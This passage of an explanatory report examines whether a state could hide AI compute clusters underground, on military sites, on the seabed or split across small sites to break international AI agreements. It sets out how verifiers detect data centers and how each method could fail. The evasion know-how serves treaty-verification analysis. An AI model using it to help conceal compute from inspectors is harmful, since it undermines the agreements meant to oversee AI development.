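# Hiding AI Data Centers Underground or Inside Military Sites

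## What hiding a data center means and how large the thing hidden would be

Several proposed international agreements would limit how much computing anyone may use to develop artificial intelligence. To check compliance, the parties would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are. A state that wanted to exceed the limit in secret might hide a cluster in a bunker, mine or tunnel, or inside a military or intelligence site that outsiders are not allowed to enter. How plausible either plan is depends partly on how big the cluster has to be and how much electricity it needs.

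### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI systems and run them for users. The computers sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that tracks the industry, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. That rack draws over 100 kW, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a common rack in an ordinary data center. The rest of the site powers and cools the racks with a substation, backup generators (usually diesel), pumps and a lot of cooling equipment.

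Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, because its chips do no mechanical work, store almost no energy, and send out a negligible amount in the signals on data cables. So a site that draws 150 MW must remove roughly 150 MW of heat for as long as it runs. Liquid coolant carries the heat from metal plates on the chips to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. These chillers and towers are the main thing analysts look for in satellite images.

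### Why agreements start from a list of sites

A trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Chips are expensive physical objects that few factories can make, so most proposals regulate the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted until it is safe. The agreement would give each state 120 days to gather all but its smallest clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then visit in person, because with current technology they can check what a chip is doing only if they know where it is.

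In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split enforcement into watching the chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. If it fails, inspectors see only what each state chooses to show them.

### Existence, location and use

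A state can hide a data center's existence, hide only its location, or hide only what its computers are doing.

A data center's existence, location and use can be hidden separately. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, so its existence was public. But according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the public did not know that the site lay near Al Dhafra Air Base. Iran's armed forces then released a video in April 2026 with a map purporting to show the site, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location. A data center's use is often better hidden than its existence or location, even at commercial sites. Epoch AI can identify a data center from its chillers without knowing for sure which company's models run inside.

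A bunker helps hide a data center's existence and location. It does very little to hide its use, because the rock overhead doesn't limit what inspectors can examine once they reach the racks. A closed site, meaning a known military, weapons or intelligence installation, hides a data center's use better than its existence or location. The site is already on maps, and a large new building there will probably show up in satellite images. But the host has a standing reason to keep foreigners out (and perhaps a legal exemption), and an innocent explanation for the guards and the power lines. Outsiders can see the building and still not know whether its chips are simulating warheads, processing payroll or training a forbidden model.

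A state could partly hide both a data center's site and its use by digging a tunnel inside a military base. The distinction still matters because a verifier needs better searching to find a hidden site, but needs a right of entry to detect hidden use, since satellites cannot substitute for that access.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that the seabed is an unlikely place to hide a cluster compared with underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

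### Burying computers to keep them running

A data center can be put underground to protect it from attack as well as to hide it, and in 2026 secrecy was not the leading reason. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and the company had given up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones.

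The Straits Times reported that UAE officials are considering splitting the planned AI campus into a network of sites, adding air defenses and building some of it underground. The most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) mentions the campus alongside Dubai's new airport, which may also put some of its infrastructure below ground, though presumably not to hide it.

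A hardened site (one built to survive attack) is not necessarily an undeclared site (one a state should have reported and did not), though either may be underground. A state that digs for protection can do so openly, declaring the site and admitting inspectors. If burying data centers becomes normal, verifiers can no longer treat a tunnel with a substation beside it as suspicious in itself. But a state with an honest reason to dig has little excuse for not declaring the site, so verifiers would have reason to question an undeclared one.

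Cost would not prevent a state from building a data center underground. A bunker builder quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* put underground construction at about twice the cost of building above ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Even doubling all of the $12 billion would raise the total by only about a third. Brookings doubts, however, that hardening reliably stops long campaigns by cheap drones or attacks on the power supply, which must connect to the surface.

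### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the industry's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI defines it as 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

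Most published estimates of the power needed by a cluster of 100,000 H100s run from about 130 to 150 MW, though Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder, lower figure of 10 MW per 10,000 GPUs. The GPUs alone draw about 70 MW, or 700 watts each. Teague and colleagues add the rest of the servers and the network to reach about 150 MW. Epoch AI's general-purpose ratios provide a rough check. Multiplying 70 MW by 1.74 for servers and other computing equipment gives 122 MW of "IT power". Multiplying that by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses at an efficient site gives 146 MW, and by 1.4 at a less efficient one, 171 MW.

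The reference site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a facility power, meaning everything the site draws, of about 150 MW. That figure may be slightly low if the cooling is inefficient, as it could well be underground. The size is realistic for serious AI work, since xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly that much hardware.

The reference site also represents only one chip generation. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's running record of one Google data center in Nebraska, shows how fast computing per watt can change. Each building there adds about 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in April 2024, holds some 40,000 H100-equivalents, which is less computing per watt than H100s provide. The third, from mid-2026, holds about 111,000. Epoch AI projects 401,000 for a fifth in 2028, ten times the first building's computing for the same electricity. That projection is uncertain because the land for the fifth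 building was still bare in May 2026. Epoch AI also has to infer which chips Google installs.

With 20% added for cooling and losses at Omaha, the facility power for different cluster sizes comes out like this:

| H100-equivalents | Using H100s | Using chips like Omaha's in mid-2026 | Using chips projected for Omaha in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.85 MW | 0.24 MW |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 8.5 MW | 2.4 MW |
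| 100,000 | 150 MW | 85 MW | 24 MW |
| 1 million | 1,500 MW | 850 MW | 240 MW |

A tunnel with power and cooling for 150 MW could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents if the state filled it with H100s, and over 600,000 if it filled it with 2028 chips. The larger figure depends on the state being able to get enough 2028 chips. Under a working agreement, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory, so the hidden stock would mostly be chips made before the agreement, plus any that escaped tracking afterwards.

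### How much a violation would take

The reference site is about as large as the leading data centers of mid-2024, which had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Since then, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site by computing is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. The largest by power is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI adds 20 to 50% to IT power to estimate total facility power, so each site draws well over a gigawatt at full load. Hiding one of them would mean hiding about ten times the computing of the reference site.

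A state could break most of the proposed agreements with far less than that. These agreements set their limits mainly in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four of them. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below what near-frontier models used in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10²⁷. Both also cap computing speed, *A Narrow Path* at 10¹⁹ operations per second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁰, and would require licenses well below those ceilings.

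We can convert a FLOP limit into a number of chips by assuming that the violator runs them for 100 days at half their peak speed. One H100 would then perform about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations. The speed caps convert directly into chip counts, using the chip's speed at 16-bit precision.

| What the agreement bans | H100-equivalents needed to break it | Facility power, using H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | about 230 | 0.35 MW |
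| Training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2,300 | 3.5 MW |
| Training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | about 230,000 | 350 MW |
| Computing speed above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | about 10,000 | 15 MW |
| Computing speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | about 100,000 | 150 MW |

These sizes differ by a factor of a thousand. Hiding 230 H100s doesn't require an underground site, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a hundred fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Scher and colleagues' draft would require any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, so keeping three eight-H100 servers in a back room would be a violation. The rule is meant to slow cheating more than to catch every such room. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

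Bunkers and closed sites become useful further down the table, or when a state wants much more than the minimum. The second case seems more likely to warrant concern, since a government that risks being caught presumably wants something worth having. The reference site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and 10²⁵ in two or three days, but it would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁷.

Better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues would try to stop this trend by restricting research on algorithms. If the trend continued, an agreement would also have to lower its limits at the same pace to keep covering the same abilities. After three years, the ban that now takes 230,000 H100-equivalents to break would have to be strict enough that fewer than 9,000 could break it.

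## The case that frontier-scale compute is too large to hide

Many people who design AI agreements doubt that a state could hide a cluster large enough to matter. Training a model that rivals the world's best takes as much electricity as a power station produces, specialized buildings and, at the largest sites, thousands of construction workers. These all leave observable traces, which analysts call signatures. Electricity arrives through substations and high-voltage lines, the buildings cover many hectares, and workers talk. Suppliers also keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a data center needs many specialized parts besides AI chips, so the companies that sell those parts could help reveal a hidden one. A state would have to suppress all these signatures for years, because a verifier who noticed even one could start asking questions.

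In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes a US–China agreement proposed by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He writes that most AI chips sit in giant data centers that use "entire power plants' worth of electricity - so hard to hide". The forecasters would trace the rest through sales records, and they estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI made a similar point about cooling when it launched its database of data centers in November 2025: "It's hard to hide the massive chillers". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* finds it "highly unlikely" that a violator's operation would stay secret even if the training were spread across many sites.

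The 98.5% is a rough guess. The AI Futures Project's own *Additional research for Plan A* cites "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and different intuitions within the team. The missing 1.5% is also significant. Epoch AI put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so 1.5% is about 225,000, enough for two reference sites if one state somehow held all of it.

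The most official statement of this view is in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General. The brief represents the Board's view, not the UN's. It lists "Compute is detectable" as one of five reasons for building verification around computing power, arguing that large clusters need so many physical resources that they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish that large clusters are hard to hide. Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's draft agreement, and Mauricio Baker both took part in the expert roundtable behind the brief, so it is not wholly independent of their work.

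War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more cautious and calls the monitoring of computing power only "moderately transparent". It argues that data centers and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require identified data centers to produce logs.

Much of the argument rests on electricity use. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 sites that could together draw 19.6 GW at full capacity, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power at a single site has grown almost as fast, so a state that wanted to match the largest sites in secret would have to hide a bigger one each year.

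### How analysts find and measure a data center

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. These often give only a town or county, so analysts search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned much of the county for freshly cleared land and zoomed in on the buildings there. They recognized the design from an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs.

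A warehouse can have the same shape from above, so the analysts look for three kinds of equipment on or around the building. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation usually looks like a gray slab covered in electrical gear, though in China it is often inside its own building.

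The cooling units also give an estimate of power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power of the computers then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting rather than computers. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 or 1.4, as for the reference site. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow that corresponds to about 212 MW. The close match supports the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity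 the building uses.

In principle, a unit's true capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it, but actual errors have been smaller. Where other evidence gives a site's power, the model's figure has been 77% to 118% of it, and Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so errors on new sites may be larger. A verifier could tolerate even a factor of two, because an estimate for the reference site would then fall between 75 and 300 MW, and any figure in that range would be worth investigating.

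Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. They catch such errors by comparing sources. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

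The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that is close to the reference site in size, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, analysts judged one of the data center's buildings operational in August 2026 partly because some cooling-tower fans had left colored smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing. With Huawei's chips, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW for its computers, compared with about 122 MW with H100s, so a state that depended on Huawei's chips would have more electricity use to hide.

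By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had located an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 15% when its database launched with 13 American sites. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%. The estimate also doesn't measure how much capacity Epoch AI can find when it looks, because its analysts put the biggest sites first, cover the United States best and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. Much of the missing share is therefore computing they haven't yet looked for. They acknowledge that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

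### Tests on known sites

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied similar methods to two known sites, in the UAE and Tennessee. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check.

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the UAE. A satellite image from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can evidently reveal a developer's exaggeration, but finding the site without the announcements would have been harder. In May 2024, five months before the first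 announcement, the land held some temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have been for almost any construction project.

The analysis of the other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. Another looked about the same size, which suggested it would supply about as much, and the utility's figures matched that estimate. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged much more widely, from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

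Aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, when by the study's account xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. But the location of Colossus was already public, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown, because the buildings may look too generic.

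Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate satellite detection of data center construction as highly feasible within a year. But they doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. They suggest that cooling may be the key difference.

Software could do the initial search of a whole country for data centers. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

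Four small sites are too few to fix the cutoff precisely, but cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect one near 10 MW. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Ten thousand H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

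The 150 MW reference site is far above Clymer's cutoff. But a perfect score on known data centers doesn't show how many other buildings the program would flag by mistake. If a country had a million large buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check.

### Nobody was hiding these sites

All this evidence comes from data centers that nobody tried to hide. Khazna issued press releases about Ajman, and the Memphis utility published a map of the Colossus substations. Koopmanschap and Barten state that their detection estimates assume no deliberate concealment. A state with a secret cluster would not announce it, and could keep the permits out of public databases. Epoch AI would then lose most of the text it uses to start its searches, and analysts would have to find the site from satellite images, the task for which those images are weakest.

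The main visual clue, cooling fans, might disappear too. Counting fans works because the cooling equipment stands outdoors, but a buried or disguised site may have none in view. Amazon's standard data centers, which aren't designed for secrecy, already show no obvious fans from above, and one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each building. A buried site would still have to release its heat, perhaps where a thermal camera could detect it, but the chiller counts in Texas don't show that this would work.

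For the argument to hold against a state that is trying to hide a cluster, most of the following would have to be true:

1. A secret cluster worth the risk has to be large, and most of it has to be in one place.
2. Its waste heat comes out somewhere that sensors can distinguish it from other heat.
3. Its electricity comes from a power line or plant that outsiders can notice and the state can't easily explain away.
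4. If the site is underground, the digging leaves spoil (excavated rock and earth), traffic or vibration, and someone notices before the chips have done their work.
5. Inspectors can get into a suspicious site, even if it is a weapons laboratory or a military base.

A verifier who spots a hidden data center's heat, electricity use or digging may not need the other two signs. Small clusters are harder to detect because all their signatures are weak. Satellites also can't show how chips are used, which is harder to verify without access to the site.

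## The case that a determined state could hide some, and whether it would matter

People who think a state could hide an AI cluster mostly mean one near the size of the reference site, not a gigawatt campus like New Carlisle. Some of them would respond by tracking the chips instead of looking for buildings. Others accept that some chips will stay hidden and want an agreement under which a small hidden cluster wouldn't matter much.

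### What open research can't rule out

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verifiers to find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. They conclude that if a state tries to hide a site, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

They reach this conclusion by asking how each detection method could fail. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records would show a heavy load that barely changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have loads like that too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated combined capacity of over 10 GW. A state could also generate its own power and leave no record at a utility. Network traffic reveals little, because the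 heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site, and the operator can cut the site off from the internet. Vibration sensors have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

Each method might fail, but they wouldn't necessarily all fail at once. If four independent methods each had only a 40% chance of finding a site, the site would escape all four about 13% of the time. Real methods aren't fully independent, since building inside a closed base weakens several of them together. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the probability of detection. They call active concealment under-investigated, and note that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Their conclusion is mostly about the limits of public knowledge, and much less about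 the odds a cheating state would face.

A lack of evidence is also weak grounds for ruling out hidden data centers. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a Chinese military complex contains hidden AI data centers but acknowledges that there is no public sign of large-scale AI computing there.

Production figures give a rough ceiling on how big a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for, which would fill ten reference sites if they were H100s.

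A state could have fewer chips to hide than that ceiling, or more. The unaccounted chips are scattered among many owners and countries, so no single state is likely to hold all of them. But a government could also order a company to hand over chips that analysts had already counted as traced, because analysts may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

### Seabed, mountain or warehouse

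Teague and colleagues think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be the easiest place for a state to put a secret cluster, a mine or excavated chamber would be harder, and the seabed would be much harder than either.

The seabed has some advantages. Seawater makes cooling easy, and existing submarine cables carry far more power than the reference site needs. At 35 meters down, about the depth of current underwater data centers, the heat from a 150 to 200 MW cluster would usually be indistinguishable from natural variation in sea temperature.

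Repairs are the main problem with putting a data center in sealed pods on the seabed. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a training run using the whole reference site would have one every half hour. Many of the fixes are manual, such as unplugging and reseating a network part or cleaning dust off a fiber connection, and nobody can do them inside a sealed pod. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would take a great deal of money and time.

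Building the cluster would also be conspicuous. Teague and colleagues estimate that it would need 75 to 100 steel pods of 2 MW each. Making the pods takes skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships.

In a mine or tunnel, technicians can walk up to the racks, and the state can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. A data center disguised as a factory or warehouse doesn't need digging, and its deliveries and commuting staff look normal. Teague and colleagues think land sites may be easier to detect than a seabed cluster once they are running, but that this probably matters less than how much easier land sites are to build unnoticed.

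The ranking of the land options is a judgment, not a finding, because they were studied only briefly, while the seabed was studied in detail. The ranking seems right, though, and it counts against bunkers. A state that wants only secrecy might do better with an ordinary warehouse than with a site dug into a mountain. The mountain would protect against attack and hide the building itself, but the state would have to dig it. The site would still need a steady workforce to keep up with repairs, and outsiders might notice people going in and out of a supposedly quiet mine.

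### Following the chips instead

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should mainly track AI chips from the factory onward and not count on finding secret data centers.

Their biggest worry is that a state could split up a cluster, putting 5,000 H100s in each of twenty places instead of 100,000 in one. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes (7.5 MW at the reference site's rate). Either figure is below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. The state might not have to build anything, because roughly 500 data centers around the world already had capacities above 10 MW. Some H100s are air-cooled, so the sites wouldn't necessarily need distinctive liquid-cooling equipment. A government could even power them with naval reactors.

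Splitting only helps if the twenty sites can train one model together. In distributed training, each site works on its own share of the data and regularly exchanges updates with the others, usually over links much slower than those inside a site. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, but its own fast network connected them. Newer methods exchange updates less often, so they can use slower links. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a state could bear the remaining penalty. As an illustration, they say that a government that had decided to cheat could easily afford a 30% increase in cost.

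Splitting a cluster across several sites makes each one harder to see, but it also requires more buildings, staff and data links, and investigators who find one site could then find the rest.

Searching for buildings is also inefficient. Over 80% of data center power went to non-AI work when Scher and Thiergart wrote, so inspectors would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites. Some of those sites run classified government networks, and getting inspectors into them would use up political goodwill for nothing.

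Chips, by contrast, come from very few factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They don't think any state could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

The simplest version of chip tracking needs no new technology. Inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a more ambitious version, a chip would prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so this version needs better tamper-proofing than current chips have.

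If tracking works, the search for hidden clusters has to be done only once, and only for chips made before the agreement. But those older chips are a serious gap. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China after years of American export controls, through routes that included university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Export controls are a harsher test than an agreement would be, because China isn't helping to enforce them. Still, smuggled chips would be an obvious starting stock for a secret cluster, since their owners already have reasons to keep them out of the records. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, but they expect monitoring chips to be more reliable.

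### Whether a hidden cluster could win a race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that someone may cheat on an AI agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, make all AI research public, and move nearly all their chips into data centers that the other side can audit. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of the early 2030s. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The group has some political reach, as Vice President JD Vance read its previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

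In its analysis of covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before the United States had unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the forecasters see a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

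The claim on Astral Codex Ten that the two governments could track 98.5% of chips therefore looks close to the bad end of the range. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in a podcast about the plan, about 99% for the share of AI computing in large data centers that states could declare.

The same percentage would amount to far more chips by 2029 than it does today, because the world's stock is growing quickly. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The forecasters' median for a covert project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it, was 1.5 million, or fifteen times the computing capacity of the reference site. With chips as efficient as those projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a project of that size would draw about 360 MW. One branch of the scenario has a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would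 need 120 MW with the same chips, somewhat less power than the reference site uses.

The AI Futures Project thinks even a covert project of this size would lose. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much computing power as everyone else was using for research. Alexander reports that the group estimates the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and with it a decisive advantage over other countries.

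That estimate is a length of time. To turn it into a probability of success, one would also have to guess how long the agreement would last and how long the project would stay hidden. The forecasters think someone would very likely detect a project of that size, but they are less sure without the reliable lie detectors and better monitoring tools that the scenario assumes will exist by 2040.

Some readers doubted that the covert project would need a decade. In the group's scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only about a year after the pause would have taken full effect. If all research is public, the covert project gets nearly all the new ideas without having to develop them, so these readers asked why it would need ten years to do one year's work. The forecasters reply that the year's work would have used an enormous amount of computing. If progress depended on computing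 alone, a project with one two-hundredth as much would need 200 years. The estimate of just over a decade already assumes that the covert project gets a lot of help from elsewhere.

A better algorithm could still change the calculation. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have at least the raw speed of 1.5 million human brains, based on a common but very uncertain estimate of the brain's speed. If somebody found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do, the covert project would already have plenty of hardware.

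One of the scenario's authors replied that this is why the plan lets computing grow while holding back new algorithms, which, unlike computing, leak to covert projects. The policy is sensible but only partly answers the objection, because a covert project could do the forbidden research itself. Its chances of success depend on how many of the important discoveries need large experiments, and the plan's defenders think most do.

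### If everyone else has stopped

The argument that a small cluster would fall behind assumes that others are still developing AI. *AI 2040* lets lawful development continue, so a cheater has to overtake large, well-funded competitors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would halt that development. Some critics of *AI 2040* would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips.

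The reference site would have about a thousandth of the research computing in the *AI 2040* world. In 100 days, it could complete a training run about 430 times larger than the legal limit under the institute's draft. If the halt lasted for decades, the cheater could also slowly improve its methods while the limit on everyone else stayed the same. The forecasters raised this as a reason to hesitate about dismantling chip production, though they weren't sure whether it counted for or against dismantling overall.

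Supporters of a complete halt can fairly reply that a state that secretly built a smarter AI would still need factories, robots and more chips to turn it into power over other countries. If the world had given those things up, the state would have to build them, probably in view of satellites, whereas in the *AI 2040* world they exist in huge quantities and the AI might help its owner seize them. Governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would also look willing to bomb a secret cluster. One critic put the chance that spies would find one at over 70%.

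That critic also doubts that the United States or China would try to cheat in such a world, since both would be afraid of AI. This seems too optimistic, because a government that fears what AI would do in a rival's hands can still want a little more of it than the rival has.

### The cruxes

Several disagreements separate these views from the view that nothing large can be hidden:

- **How much is "large"?** The biggest sites may be impossible to hide, but a state could break the stricter agreements with a few megawatts.
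- **Can many small sites do the work of one big one?** If distributed training works well over ordinary links, the reference site doesn't have to exist as a single place, and much of the argument from power and cooling goes with it.
- **Does hiding one signature create another?** Burying the chillers means digging, and generating power off the grid means supplying fuel. Koopmanschap and Barten show that each method has a weakness, but no public study has tested all of the methods together against a state that was trying to hide.
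- **How many chips go missing before the agreement starts?** Good tracking of new chips can't bring back old ones. A year of warning might be enough for a state to set aside several reference sites' worth.
- **Are the other parties still advancing?** The same hidden cluster could be a nuisance under one agreement and the most powerful AI project in the world under another.
- **How much proof does a government need before it acts?** The AI Futures Project's range covers what China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. Ambiguous evidence might come much sooner, and it would be worth a great deal if it gave inspectors the right to go and look.

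## Where the waste heat of an underground site goes

A data center gives off as much heat inside a mountain as it would in a field. The reference site has to move all 150 MW of its heat outside, because without cooling its halls would be too hot for the chips within minutes. A verifier could therefore look for the place where the heat comes out. How well that works depends on whether the heat leaves in air, in water or as vapor, and on what else nearby is warm.

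### The heat balance of the reference site

Air or water flowing through a site carries heat away at this rate:

heat removed per second = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

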